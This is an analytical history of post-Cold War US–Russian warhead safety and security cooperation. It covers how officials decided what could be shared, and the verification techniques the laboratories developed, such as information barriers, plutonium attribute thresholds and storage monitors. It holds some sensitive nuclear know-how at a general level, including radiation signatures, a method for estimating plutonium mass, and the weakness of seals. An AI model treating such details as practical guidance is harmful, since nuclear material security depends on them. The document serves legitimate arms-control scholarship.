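The problem of removing explosive from warhead pits shows why the specialists-only class was useful. Toevs (2023), who led plutonium disposition work at Los Alamos in the 1990s, recalls that both countries had bonded high explosive directly to the pit and later had to remove it. The Americans had found that dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) dissolves the explosive well, and they presented this at a joint meeting under the agreement. The chemical, which people also use for arthritis, was no secret. Its connection to warheads was presumably the sensitive part, because a specialist who recommends a solvent for bonded explosive reveals that his own country has bonded explosive to remove.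 Sharing this was acceptable among specialists with the same problem, but neither side would have wanted to publicize it in the 1990s. Toevs has since described it in a public report, so information can move from one class to another.

According to Vorontsova, the warhead exchange program was largely a narrow one between the two countries. Most of its work therefore belonged in the specialists-only class, which has the agreement's most detailed rules but the fewest ways to enforce them.

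### Where does "external" end?

The agreement does not define "external means". Armored blankets, guard cars, fences and seals clearly qualify. A permissive action link, the coded lock that prevents unauthorized use, is hard to call external because it acts on the weapon's own firing system. Devices such as the monitoring system that VNIIA and Sandia tested fall in between, because they stay outside the warhead but check its condition while it is in its container.

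When Sandia was designing a container for Russian pits under Nunn–Lugar, the size of the pits and the heat they gave off were delicate matters, according to Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project. Even a plain box has to fit its contents and let their heat escape, so its designers need at least some limits on both. The word "external" describes where the protection goes, but doesn't settle how much its designer may ask about the inside.

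The word "external" is just as vague about how far from the warhead a subject could be. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *John Ruminer Interview*, Ruminer, a Los Alamos engineer, recalls that a fire chief named Kravchenko wanted to bring over his counterpart from Los Alamos. Ruminer tried a sister-cities group, which had no money for it, and then the laboratory programs. The warhead exchange program accepted a proposal to share information about fires and other emergencies around facilities with nuclear material. A forest fire near a laboratory is external to the warheads, but so are earthquakes, road repairs and the local power supply. Without a definition, participants could extend the subject as far as the Steering Committee allowed.

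The vagueness probably helped at the start. To write a definition that settled the question of the monitoring system in advance, the negotiators would have had to discuss what such a system might reveal, and those talks might have lasted into 1996. Leaving the word open let officials consider the hard cases later, one proposal at a time.

Other gaps are harder to defend. Article 6 has no rule for a fact that only one country classifies, or for a joint experiment that produces a result only one of them considers secret. The sender has to mark sensitive information, which isn't possible for remarks made in casual conversation. The annex gives both governments an irrevocable license to distribute reports from their joint work to the public, with no exception for reports that contain sensitive information. A marking would presumably take precedence over the license, but the agreement has no provision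 confirming this.

### Confidentiality without enforcement

The agreement sets no penalty for leaking sensitive information. Neither government had the right to inspect the other's files, and they handled disagreements over the agreement's meaning through consultations. A country that suspected a leak could complain, stop sending papers or give notice to end the agreement, but none of these would recover the information.

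The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies concludes that work on such sensitive topics "depended ultimately on personal trust", beyond any formal arrangement. That account relies on participants, who may overstate the importance of their own friendships. The agreement's text still supports them, because it contains little else they could have relied on.

Self-interest must have helped too. The sender could hold back anything that would do real damage if leaked or misused. Both governments wanted to keep warhead information away from third countries, whatever they thought of each other. A laboratory that passed on a marked paper also risked losing visits, contracts and future papers. These incentives did much more to discourage leaks to outsiders, which had a fair chance of coming to light, than quiet misuse by the recipient's own military, which the other side might never discover.

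## Who decided what could cross, by what tests, and what was refused?

The 1994 agreement named the subjects that specialists could discuss, but each lecture, contract or machine still needed approval. Several US departments had to agree in advance on nearly everything, while the Russian president gave a general direction and the people who knew the secrets worked out the details.

### Washington: the departments had to agree

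David Nokes of Sandia told Hecker's roundtable that on the American side "everything had to be done through an interagency process". The departments with an interest in a question, mainly Energy, Defense and State, settled a common position before anyone spoke to the Russians. National Security Council staff coordinated them for the president. The negotiators then received talking points, such as those for the August 1993 meeting with Ilkaev, which set out what they could propose and how they could answer.

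Nokes found the process cumbersome and thought the bureaucracy was "geared to preventing collaboration". The laboratories adapted by choosing subjects that were likely to be approved. According to Nokes, the Americans broadly agreed to work on surety because it was worthwhile and raised few classification problems. The laboratories therefore did much of the selection before any official saw a proposal, and the known refusals probably understate how much they held back.

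Jerry Freedman, who had moved from Sandia to the Pentagon and then to the Department of Energy, faced the same problem in 1996. Russian proposals were arriving quickly, and he had to work out how to "describe and package" them so that wary officials in both countries would approve them.

In March 1996, President Clinton set the policy himself in a directive on scientific cooperation with Russia. It covered stockpile safety and security and the monitoring of a nuclear test ban. The Clinton Presidential Library's catalog entry for *PDD-47* (1996) dates the directive 4 March. The James Martin Center's timeline gives 21 March, but the library holds the record, so its date is more likely to be right.

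Steve Andreasen, who worked on the directive at the National Security Council, denied that it was only about the test ban. He said it was meant to keep the specialists competent, but its purposes also included greater transparency and the "safe and secure maintenance and drawdown of the Russian nuclear stockpile". Andreasen traced the directive to the 1993 policy review and meetings in late 1995. He also mentioned the Moscow summit of April 1996, which cannot have influenced a document signed in March.

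The warhead exchange had been in force for nine months when the directive widened the cooperation to the science of maintaining warheads without testing them. Knowing that the president was on their side must also have helped supporters of a project, although departments could still refuse.

### Moscow: general guidance, with details from the institutes

Lev Ryabev of Minatom said that Russia had nothing as detailed as Clinton's directive. President Yeltsin's guidance was "very general" and had three points: Russia needed a test ban treaty, the ban should cover even the smallest nuclear explosion, and monitoring should be comprehensive. Ryabev and his minister, Viktor Mikhailov, discussed these points at Minatom. Specialists at the weapons institutes then wrote the detailed instructions. The Foreign Ministry coordinated the work, and one of its officials, Grigory Berdennikov, chaired the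 group.

This arrangement let people who knew which facts mattered make the decisions. Ryabev also vetted projects for the International Science and Technology Center, and he said he could tell immediately which ones were possible. A department in Washington could hardly have worked that way, because its officials had to justify decisions to other departments. But the Russian arrangement depended on the ministry wanting the cooperation, and the security services seem to have had little part in the early decisions, though they stepped in later.

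Mikhailov's instruction to Arkady Brish shows how informal the Russian rules could be. The Americans invited Brish, a veteran weapons engineer at VNIIA, to give a series of lectures to their specialists. Mikhailov supported the idea and told him he could explain the broad approaches but should not go into details. Brish then spoke at Sandia to a large audience, which asked questions. He remembered trying to convey the role of nuclear weapons in keeping the peace.

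As Brish told it, the minister gave him no list of forbidden facts and trusted him to judge what counted as a detail. Under that instruction, he could have explained that a firing system should stay inoperable after a crash without describing the circuit that kept it that way. This rule works well for a speaker with decades of experience who is free to decline a question, but it would work poorly for a junior engineer or anyone who had to hand over a complete set of drawings.

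### The Moscow Protocol

Clinton and Yeltsin met at Hyde Park, New York, in October 1995 and agreed that their experts should discuss scientific cooperation under a test ban. In December, delegations led by Ryabev and Victor Reis of the Department of Energy met at the American embassy in London. Freedman asked Ryabev what worried him most about maintaining the Russian stockpile without tests. Ryabev answered "people," because warheads would change subtly over the years, and staff who had never designed or tested one would not be able to recognize the changes or judge the risk.

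Reis and Ryabev signed a protocol in Moscow on 24 June 1996. Freedman and Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF had prepared the text and argued over its difficult points so intensely that neither chose to attend the signing.

The briefing slides *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* list the protocol's conditions. The work was to stay in the fundamental science of materials, computation and experiments. Topics had to be unclassified, specialists were to avoid direct applications to nuclear warheads, and the exchanges were meant to benefit both countries. These conditions closely resemble the ground rules American officials drafted in 1995.

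The protocol set up three working groups: one on basic science, one on warhead safety and security, and one on monitoring a test ban. The safety and security group absorbed the existing warhead exchange agreement. The condition about direct applications cannot have held literally for that group, since research on protecting a warhead from fire applies directly to warheads. It must have been meant mainly for the science group.

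That group needed it because its topics all matter to a weapons designer. They included how materials behave under sudden loads, how instabilities grow, how to model high explosives for safety assessments, and how to record fast experiments with materials that flow like liquids under pressure. Another topic was equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. A designer needs the equation for plutonium, but the slides specify "mutually agreed materials", so specialists could compare their methods on a harmless metal and apply them to plutonium at home.

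Ryabev acknowledged that the joint science gave no practical solutions for warheads, but said it deepened the institutes' understanding and had a positive effect on the Russians who looked after the stockpile. The ban on direct applications kept the two sides from applying the science to warheads together, but it could not stop the scientists from using what they had learned. Both governments presumably understood this, since keeping those scientists competent was one of the aims.

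### Fast computers

After Mikhailov met the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, the Russians believed that the United States would provide them with modern high-speed computers. Freedman recalled that the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer of such computers. Reis tried to change their minds but failed, and the matter remained a sore point for years.

The refusal is easy to understand, because a fast computer that can calculate how a warhead's explosive behaves in a fire can also calculate the yield of a new design. Under a test ban, designers would have to use such calculations to replace much of what they had learned from explosions. An American supplier could not have known what the institute ran on the computer.

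Yet the protocol's list of topics included algorithms for massively parallel computers, so American scientists could discuss how to solve equations on machines that their government would not let the Russians have. The distinction made some sense, because both sides could contribute mathematics to such a discussion, whereas a shipment of computers would have strengthened only the Russians.

The way the refusal came about did more damage than necessary. Either O'Leary had offered something the other departments had not cleared, or Mikhailov had mistaken a friendly remark for a promise, and talking points are meant to prevent both.

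### Classified data on the stockpiles, 1994–95

The biggest failure was over warhead numbers. In May 1992, a CIA official told Congress that Russia had about 30,000 warheads, give or take 5,000. *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* (Bukharin and Luongo, 1999) calls that margin staggering. In January 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to make the reduction of nuclear weapons transparent and irreversible, and a joint working group began work in May. At their September summit, the presidents agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of warheads and weapon-usable material (Hafemeister, *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*).

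American law restricted what the United States could share with Russia. The Atomic Energy Act classifies data on weapon design and the production of nuclear material as Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* prohibits the government from exchanging such data with other nations except where a later section of the act permits it. Until 1994, that section allowed cooperation on civilian matters, and on weapons with countries that contributed to mutual defense, which did not include Russia.

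On 5 October 1994, Congress added an exception that could include Russia. (Hafemeister places the change in the defense acts for fiscal years 1993 and 1994, but the amendment notes in the U.S. Code give the October date.) It allowed the president to authorize the sharing of secret data for four purposes:

- controlling and accounting for fissile and other weapons material
- controlling and accounting for nuclear weapons
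- verifying a treaty
- setting international standards for classifying data about weapons and fissile material

The president first had to determine that the exchange would promote both countries' security interests and not put those interests at unreasonable risk. The two governments also needed a formal "agreement for cooperation" to protect the data.

The list does not include preventing accidents. An older clause allowed exchanges on health and safety but excluded data about the design or fabrication of weapons. So even if the negotiators had succeeded, American specialists probably could not have discussed the classified side of warhead safety with their Russian colleagues. The 1994 warhead exchange agreement avoided this problem by allowing only unclassified information.

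On 10 May 1995, Clinton and Yeltsin repeated their commitment to regular exchanges of stockpile data. Their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, also ruled out any exchange until the necessary arrangements were in force, so the agreement for cooperation had to come first. According to Bukharin and Luongo, the two sides broadly agreed on how to protect the data, but the negotiation was hard and soon held up everything else. In the fall of 1995, the Russian government stopped the talks after an internal review. They had still not resumed four years later, according to Barth's (1999) Congressional Research Service report on monitoring warhead dismantlement.

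Bukharin and Luongo collected several explanations from participants and observers: uncertainty about Russia's presidential election, poor coordination among Russian agencies, a lack of interest at Minatom, resistance from the Federal Security Service (FSB), and inconsistent attention from senior Americans. Hafemeister relays three from Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist: Russia had a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own facilities, and the United States never offered enough money or strategic advantage to overcome Russian reluctance.

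The 1996 election seems a weak explanation, since Ryabev signed the Moscow Protocol between the two rounds of voting. Secrecy was a real obstacle, but Russia relaxed it under a separate deal in which the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads for reactor fuel. Hafemeister writes that a $100 million advance payment made it easier for Russia to accept closer monitoring at its plants.

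Bunn's point about incentives therefore looks strongest, and it fits Minatom's lack of interest. The ministry had quickly drafted the warhead exchange agreement because it wanted technical help and contacts, but it would have gained little by telling the Americans how many warheads it had. With the ministry indifferent and the FSB opposed, nobody in the Russian system had much reason to push the agreement through.

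Signing it might not have been enough either. Hafemeister points out that another section of the Atomic Energy Act would have required the president to consider whether Russian nuclear exports were helping other countries' weapons programs, and Russia had agreed to finish a reactor in Iran.

The Jamestown Foundation reported that, according to American officials and arms control specialists, the impasse had halted cooperation on several important security issues. But the warhead exchange continued. Because the unclassified exchange had its own agreement, it did not have to wait for the classified one. Its first workshop took place by the end of November 1995, and specialists from all three Russian institutes toured American laboratories that November and December.

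### Computer models of dismantlement

After the official talks collapsed, the Department of Energy quietly approved laboratory research on the narrower question of how inspectors could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled. Specialists first discussed it at a workshop in Snezhinsk in late 1995. In 1996, Sandia and VNIITF signed a contract for a joint study with about $400,000 in funding. Bukharin and Luongo write that the project's success helped overcome skepticism at Minatom's headquarters. By mid-1999, according to Barth, the laboratories had signed 36 contracts.

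The subject was so sensitive that the specialists worked only with hypothetical scenarios, table-top mock-ups and computer models. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF told Hecker's roundtable that his institute had developed such a model, which could help train inspectors. But he said that when his colleagues wanted to work on computer modeling of dismantlement, "the authorities did not agree". He gave no date for the refusal.

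Both statements can be true if the refused work was more realistic. A model of an imaginary plant can run on invented figures, but a model for making dismantlement safer at a real plant needs the actual order in which the parts come off, how long each step takes and how much material goes into each container. Brish could follow Mikhailov's instruction by ending a sentence early, but a computer model is of no use with half of its figures missing. Voznyuk described a similar problem with methods for showing that a country was dismantling its warheads, which the authorities also rejected. He said it was difficult to stay at a conceptual level because "you have to get specific".

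The security services had already intervened once, in November 1998, when they interrupted the contracts and then slowed them while Russian agencies reviewed the program. Bukharin and Luongo connect this to the Helsinki summit of March 1997, where Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that the next arms control treaty should include measures on the destruction of warheads. Until then the program had been fairly obscure, but the summit brought it to the attention of political leaders and security specialists.

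### Five tests inferred from these cases

The two governments wrote down general conditions, such as those in the Moscow Protocol, but apparently wrote no checklist for individual proposals. The five tests below are inferred from what officials approved and refused, and officials at the time may not have put them in these words.

1. Can the safeguard be separated from the weapon?
2. Would explaining it expose a weakness?
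3. Is it already public?
4. Do both countries gain?
5. Could a third party misuse it?

Whether a technology could be separated from warhead design explains more of the decisions than any other test. People can use an armored blanket without knowing anything about the warhead inside it, but a fast computer is as useful for designing warheads as for making them safe. Neutron generators are harder to classify. VNIIA, a Russian institute, made them for civilian customers, but nuclear weapons also use them to start the chain reaction. Yuri Barmakov of VNIIA counted them among the most constructive subjects of the joint work. The specialists presumably kept to the civilian kind, though much of the engineering must be similar.

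The concern about revealing weaknesses also applied to classified exchanges. Bukharin and Luongo thought that even under an agreement to share secrets, each country would withhold some facts, such as the security features built into modern American warheads and a warhead's sensitivity to nearby nuclear explosions. The United States also classified the dates and times of weapon movements, which would be valuable to an attacker. Still, Paul White of Los Alamos listed insider threats among the later subjects of the warhead exchange, and these are hard to discuss usefully without giving some idea of how one's own precautions might fail. The two sides could probably share a general method for assessing insider threats, but not an account of a particular site.

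Legal status mattered more than whether something was already public. Bukharin and Luongo saw little reason to worry about exchanging general principles of nuclear physics and warhead design, because both countries knew them well. But American officials could not share even trivial classified facts without an agreement for cooperation. The US government also refused to let the Russian weapons institutes have fast computers that American companies sold on the open market.

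The test of mutual gain is the best documented, since it appears in both the protocol's conditions and the 1994 change to American law. Officials did not insist on it for each item. When Livermore specialists presented the solvent DMSO in 2000, the Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift". The Americans already had the method and gained nothing technical by sharing it, though they may have benefited from a lower chance of an accident in Russia. The stockpile talks failed even though both governments stood to gain. Each wanted the other to give up an advantage. Moscow wanted proof that the United States was eliminating the warheads it held in reserve, and Washington wanted the same proof for Russia's much larger stock of short-range weapons.

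Fear of misuse by third parties explains why the two countries wanted common criteria for publishing information about warheads. It does not explain why Russia withheld its stockpile totals, which would not help anyone build a bomb. It is also hard to reconcile with both governments' approval of the protocol's science topics, since a country with a secret weapons program would have wanted to learn how Russian and American experts modeled explosives and instabilities.

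The five tests are also limited because each applies to one item at a time. Bukharin and Luongo warned that an analyst could combine small pieces of information with intelligence from other sources and use computer models to reconstruct a design. In 1989, the Soviet government let a group of American scientists measure the radiation from a warhead on the cruiser *Slava*. Minatom officials later told Bukharin that the security services were unhappy because the group had recorded the complete gamma-ray spectrum, which held far more information than anyone needed to show that a warhead was there.

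The November 1998 interruption of the dismantlement research fits the five tests worst. The research had been going on for about three years, using hypothetical scenarios and with Minatom's consent. Some of the work was moving from paper studies to equipment demonstrations, which may have added to the security services' concern. But Bukharin and Luongo's account suggests that the main change was in who was paying attention to the work, which none of the five tests covers.

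## How could specialists help and check each other without revealing secrets?

After officials approved a project, the specialists still had to carry it out without revealing more than they intended. A security officer could rule out a topic, but it often took an engineer to see that a cable, a box's dimensions or a hesitation before an answer might reveal something. The laboratories seem to have developed their methods project by project, starting with the nuclear tests of 1988.

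### Filtering the test-site cables

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country used the hydrodynamic method to measure one of the other's nuclear explosions from close by. Specialists ran a cable into the ground near the device. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed more and more of the cable. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so they could estimate the yield from how quickly the cable shortened.

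The filter that eased Soviet worries about stray electromagnetic signals in the cable removed high frequencies without spoiling the measurement. It could do this because the nuclear reaction is over in about a millionth of a second, while the shock wave takes hundreds of times longer to crush the cable.

The visitors got the yield. From the request for a filter, they also learned which part of the pulse worried Soviet designers, and the filter's cutoff frequency would have given them some idea of how fast the hidden process was. This disclosure did little harm, since American designers already knew the physics. Evgeny Avrorin of VNIITF told Hecker's roundtable that the two sides learned from the tests how to work together "at the edge of the classified task area".

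Filtering works only when the secret and the useful information are in different parts of the signal, but a warhead's radiation often carries both in the same part.

### Designing a container for an object the owner won't describe

In 1992 Sandia's job was to design a container for Russia to transport pits and store them long-term. The American team first met its main Russian contact, Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, in Omaha that summer. The container had to survive accidents and meet the criteria of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those criteria made discussion easier because both sides could talk about crashes and fires in terms of an international standard, without mentioning a particular warhead.

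Jerry Freedman recalled two delicate matters, the size of the Russian pits and their heat. The heat is sensitive because weapon-grade plutonium produces a little over two watts per kilogram as it decays. Anyone who knows a pit's exact heat output can divide by that figure and get a good estimate of how much plutonium is inside.

A container designer can work with just an upper limit, as the users of VNIIEF's protective dome can. If the Russians had said only that no pit gave off more than 20 watts of heat (an invented figure), the engineers could have designed for 20 watts. They would have learned that a pit contained less than about nine kilograms of plutonium, which would have told them very little, since the Nagasaki bomb used about six. An upper limit on diameter works the same way.

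Generous limits, however, lead to an oversized container, which is heavier and takes up more storage space. The owner therefore has a practical reason to give tighter limits than it would if secrecy were the only concern. A request for several sizes of container would also be a clue to how many kinds of pit there were.

### Passing on a solvent

Livermore specialists presented DMSO, a solvent for bonded explosive, at the June 2000 dismantlement workshop in Sarov. It offered a gentler way to remove explosive, which was valuable after a pit cracked at Pantex in 1992. John Ruminer of Los Alamos led the American delegation, which included people from all three weapons laboratories, the Pantex plant, the Nevada Test Site and the Department of Defense.

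This kind of advice is easy to give because the recipient can check it alone. A Russian chemist could put a small piece of Russian explosive in DMSO and see what happened, without having to show the Americans the explosive or trust their test data.

The presentation confirmed that American warheads contained bonded explosive. It may also have helped a good chemist narrow down which explosive the Americans had been dissolving, since a solvent that readily dissolves one may barely affect another. When the Russians called the method a gift, they in turn confirmed that they had the same problem and suggested that they had no equally good method of their own. Neither side had to discuss the information that mattered most to a designer, such as the shape of the parts and how they fitted together.

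The workshop also let each side form a view of the other's procedures. Ruminer said the Americans left confident that Russian safety procedures for dismantlement were as rigorous as their own, and that even the paperwork was as onerous. But they had not watched a Russian crew take a weapon apart. Experienced engineers can probably tell from a few hours of technical talk whether their colleagues have thought seriously about an operation, but they can't tell whether a tired shift at the plant follows the written steps.

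### Negative guidance

In the DMSO case, the Americans described their own method. Negative guidance lets an expert help without doing so. The partner explains its plan, and the expert says only whether it is on the right track.

The United States had used this approach with France, as the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman described in *Foreign Policy* in 1989. From the early 1970s, American specialists listened to French weapons scientists explain their work and told them when they were going wrong. Ullman compared this to Twenty Questions. The French could avoid years of failed experiments, and the Americans could maintain that they had not handed over a design.

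American specialists later used negative guidance with the Russians on tamper protection, the features that stop an unauthorized person from opening or altering a weapon. In a hypothetical case, a Russian engineer might propose a switch that disables the weapon when someone removes a cover. An American colleague might reply that a thief could get in without touching the cover. The Russian would learn that the idea needs more work, but not what American weapons do instead.

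In Twenty Questions, a player with twenty truthful yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). A series of well-chosen questions to an expert can likewise reveal a design almost as surely as a lecture could. Refusing to answer a question doesn't solve the problem if the expert has freely answered every earlier one. Even a single warning can disclose something, since the listener may wonder how the expert learned of that weakness.

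The partner takes a larger risk than the expert because it has to describe its idea first. France took that risk with an ally, but a Russian who described a real tamper-protection system would have been telling a rival how Russia guarded its warheads, and the rival would have replied by pointing out the system's flaws. The partner can reduce the risk by asking about a general principle or a deliberately simplified version, though the answer is then less useful.

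Negative guidance also raises a legal problem. The warhead exchange agreement allowed only unclassified information, and an expert's "no" may draw on classified experience even if the word itself is harmless. Such guidance could stay within the rules only if a competent engineer without access to secrets would have found the answer obvious. In those cases the partner could presumably have worked it out too, given time.

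### Building two monitoring systems and swapping them

VNIIA and Sandia worked on the same problem without either having to rely on the other's design. Both wanted a device that would monitor a warhead in its container and raise an alarm if someone disturbed it. Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies designed the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), and Sandia developed the T-1 at about the same time. The T-1 combined a fiber-optic seal with a motion detector, tamper switches on its case, and temperature indicators, according to Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development*.

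The Russian system had to be tested somewhere that resembled a warhead store, but using a real store would have shown American visitors how Russia guarded its weapons. VNIIA therefore refurbished a building in the south of Moscow and, with Sandia's support, began tests there in December 1999. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann of Sandia and Sviridov and Zimovets of VNIIA, describes the facility as an unclassified representation of what goes on at a Ministry of Defense storage site.

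In the demonstration, a crane unloaded a container of hazardous cargo from a truck. Staff moved the container on a dolly to a reception room, where they inspected it, verified the cargo, attached a monitoring device and entered the container in the inventory. They then placed it at its assigned position in a vault. From there the device reported at regular intervals to an alarm station in the building and to VNIIA's main site 15 kilometers away. Officials from Minatom and the Ministry of Defense could visit to see whether the equipment interfered with normal work, which is important if soldiers are to use it every day.

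The mock-up kept American engineers away from real warheads, guards and vaults. It still revealed the general routine, because the test had to resemble Russian practice to be useful to the Russian military. A visitor could learn from it the order of steps a Russian storage site followed when a warhead arrived, but not where the sites were or how quickly guards responded to an alarm.

The two laboratories then swapped equipment, with VNIIA testing a T-1 that Sandia supplied and Sandia testing an AMIS. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told the roundtable that the tests proved both systems worked and did much the same things. The laboratories never exchanged the software or the performance data.

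They had an obvious reason to hold these back. A table of the conditions under which AMIS missed an intruder would have shown a thief how to avoid detection. Tags and seals, the devices that identify a container and show whether anyone has opened it, also had weaknesses a thief could use. Bukharin quotes Los Alamos experts on a study in which testers defeated every seal within five minutes when nobody was monitoring it.

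But without the performance data, neither side could know how well the other's system performed. Sandia could shake the Russian device, warm it up, cut its seal and see whether it raised an alarm, but it could not rule out a failure under some condition it had not thought to test. The swap could also expose secrets, because a laboratory with a working device can look for weaknesses without the owner's help.

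Apart from national pride, the main attraction of building two systems was that neither country had to attach foreign electronics to its own warheads. A Russian security officer would have had good reason to worry about an American device that sat beside a warhead and transmitted by radio. With AMIS, Russia could learn from the comparison and be reassured by it while still using a Russian-built device.

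This probably helped to bring in the Russian military. Its 12th Main Directorate supported a follow-on project called TOBOS, a Russian abbreviation for technologies that ensure the safety of dangerous systems. The project aimed to move the AMIS technique to one of the directorate's facilities, where its specialists could test it. After long discussions, the directorate offered a research center in the north of Saint Petersburg, so the Americans still did not need access to a warhead store. The specialists tested separate versions for storage, road vehicles and trains. Sviridov believed TOBOS was the only project under the warhead exchange agreement in which both countries' weapons laboratories and military agencies all took an active part. After it ended, the Russian Ministry of Defense worked on introducing some of the technologies at its sites.

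VNIIEF and Sandia applied the idea differently, letting each country monitor the other's containers remotely. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* lists trials of the T-1 alongside a Russian device called the Radio Tag. According to Bukharin, the laboratories first put readings from individual containers on the internet. They then monitored rooms with mock-up containers, and they planned to connect a real vault at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina with a facility at VNIIEF in 2001. Readings from doors and motion detectors contain no weapon design information, but over several months they would show when people worked in the building and how often they moved things.

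### Information barriers

A seal can show that nobody has opened a container since an inspector last saw it, but not that the container held a real warhead to begin with. Whether it did became an important question when the laboratories turned to monitoring dismantlement, because a country could otherwise claim credit for destroying warheads while sending dummies to the dismantlement plant. The question has proved very hard to answer. A quarter of a century later, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) still called warhead verification *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* in their title.

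The obvious approach is to measure radiation. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can pick up through the wall of a container. A detailed gamma-ray spectrum, which records how many rays arrive at each energy, identifies plutonium beyond reasonable doubt, but it also reveals far too much. Experts at the American laboratories, quoted by Bukharin, explained that an analyst could use the spectrum to estimate the material's age, set a lower limit on its mass and work out roughly how thick the surrounding layers were. The spectrum also shows the mix of plutonium isotopes (atoms of different weight). The United States had declassified the mix in its own weapon-grade plutonium in 1964, but Russian law still kept this information secret.

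Some of the gamma rays that prove plutonium is present also help to reveal its composition, so a simple filter is not enough. The laboratories therefore developed information barriers, in which the equipment takes the full measurement, analyzes it inside a sealed box and shows the inspector only an agreed yes-or-no result, usually as a green or red light.

Several precautions keep the data inside. The computer starts from a read-only disc, and its memory clears when the power goes off. A monitoring circuit cuts the power if someone opens a hatch or the software misbehaves. Shielding stops stray electronic signals, and a metal detector keeps inspectors from bringing in their own equipment.

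Even the detector's setup can reveal secrets, because someone who sees how far it stands from the container and how quickly it counts can estimate the size of the object inside. The demonstration system at Los Alamos therefore kept the detector at a fixed distance and counted for a fixed time, while a tungsten shutter adjusted automatically to let in the right amount of radiation.

### Six questions about a plutonium pit

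American specialists demonstrated this system to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real, classified pit. The system checked six attributes, properties that an object either has or lacks. The thresholds were not secret, and Bukharin lists them. Energies are in thousands of electronvolts (keV), the usual unit for gamma rays.

| Attribute | Public threshold | What the equipment measures |
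|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Gamma-ray peaks at least five standard deviations above background | Peaks at 345, 646 and 659 keV |
| The plutonium is weapon-grade | Less than 0.1 parts plutonium-240 to one part plutonium-239 | Relative size of peaks between 635 and 646 keV |
| There is enough of it | More than 500 grams | Neutrons from spontaneous fission, combined with the isotope ratio |
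| It is metal | Less than 10 percent plutonium oxide | A gamma-ray line at 870.7 keV that oxide produces, and the neutron count |
| It is old enough | Separated before 1 January 1997 | Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 |
| It is symmetrical | Each of eight groups of neutron detectors within 15 percent of the average | Neutron counts around the object |

In the mass test, the box calculates an object's plutonium mass internally and shows only whether it is above 500 grams. Most of the neutrons from weapon-grade plutonium come from plutonium-240, so the neutron count gives the amount of that isotope. Suppose the count indicates 45 grams, and the gamma rays indicate 0.06 grams of plutonium-240 for every gram of plutonium-239 (both measurements are invented). The object then contains 45 ÷ 0.06 = 750 grams of plutonium-239, or 795 grams of the two isotopes together. This is above 500 grams,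 so the light turns green.

The age test works because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years (Bukharin gives 13.2). Chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so *t* years later the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is close to 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1. For plutonium separated on the threshold date, the ratio would have been about 0.19 in August 2000. A ratio of 0.9 would mean the plutonium was about 13 years old, but the inspector would again see only a green light.

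A green light reveals that the mass is above the threshold. This is harmless at 500 grams, since nobody doubts that a pit contains at least that much. But an inspector who could change the threshold and measure again could halve the range of possible masses each time. Ten more measurements would narrow a range of four kilograms to about four grams, if the detector were that precise. The two sides therefore have to agree on fixed thresholds in advance.

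Low thresholds protect the host's secrets but make cheating easier. Bukharin reports the belief that any intact pit must have all six attributes, but a neatly rounded 600-gram lump of old weapon-grade plutonium metal should pass too. Higher thresholds would catch more fakes but also reveal more about real pits. Bukharin thought this was the most significant problem with applying attributes to whole warheads. A red light is also hard to interpret, because the inspector can't look at the data to see whether the host cheated or the detector failed.

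Uranium was harder still. As of 2001, according to Bukharin, nobody had a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium that relied only on its own radiation. Uranium-235 emits weak gamma rays, and large, dense warhead parts absorb many of them. Researchers looked instead for traces of uranium-232, a reactor-produced contaminant whose decay products emit a very penetrating gamma ray. But Russia may have made some of its weapon uranium in centrifuge plants free of this contaminant, so a genuine Russian component might have failed the test.

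### Comparing an object with a template

Another method records the radiation from one warhead or component as a template and checks whether later objects match it, so it needs no public thresholds. The Pantex plant already did this to keep track of its own pits. Its system recorded each component in a few seconds as it moved past, and could tell one type from another, but not two pits of the same type. At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, a different system fired neutrons at uranium parts and could detect a difference of about 4 percent in the amount of fissile material.

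A template is much harder to fool than a list of six attributes, but it is a secret that somebody has to store safely between inspections, while an attribute system can erase its data once the light has come on. The inspector also has to be sure that the first object was a real warhead. If the host supplied a dummy as the reference, every later copy of the dummy would match. American specialists could not agree how to deal with these problems, and after 1999 they concentrated on attributes. Bukharin thought they should ideally have pursued both.

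Sandia Lab News' *Warhead monitor captures radiation signals* describes a Sandia device with a more modest purpose, the "Radiation Continuity Checker." It would sit on top of a container, measure a radiation signature and then report only whether the contents were still there and undisturbed. It would not store classified information. It could show that nobody had swapped the contents since monitoring began, but not what they were at the start.

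Russian specialists also proposed a way to hide the secret shapes of a warhead's casing and explosive parts without electronics. Behind a shroud, a water jet would cut through each part and a metal plate placed behind it. Inspectors would then examine the remains of the plate. A cut plate would show only that the jet had been running, so inspectors would still need some other reason to believe that a warhead part had been in front of it.

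VNIITF demonstrated many of its own techniques on stand-ins. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WSSX* gallery show its equipment for finding and destroying explosives, demonstrated with a model assembly, and an X-ray device for identifying nuclear components. With a model, everyone in the room can see everything, including the raw data. But a method that works well on a simple model may fail on a real warhead, or reveal something about the warhead that the model did not contain. The Los Alamos demonstration on a real pit was therefore the more convincing test.

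### Who builds the box?

The hardest problem to solve with information barriers is that both sides have to trust the same machine. The host wants to be certain that it hides the data, and the inspector wants to be certain that its green light is accurate.

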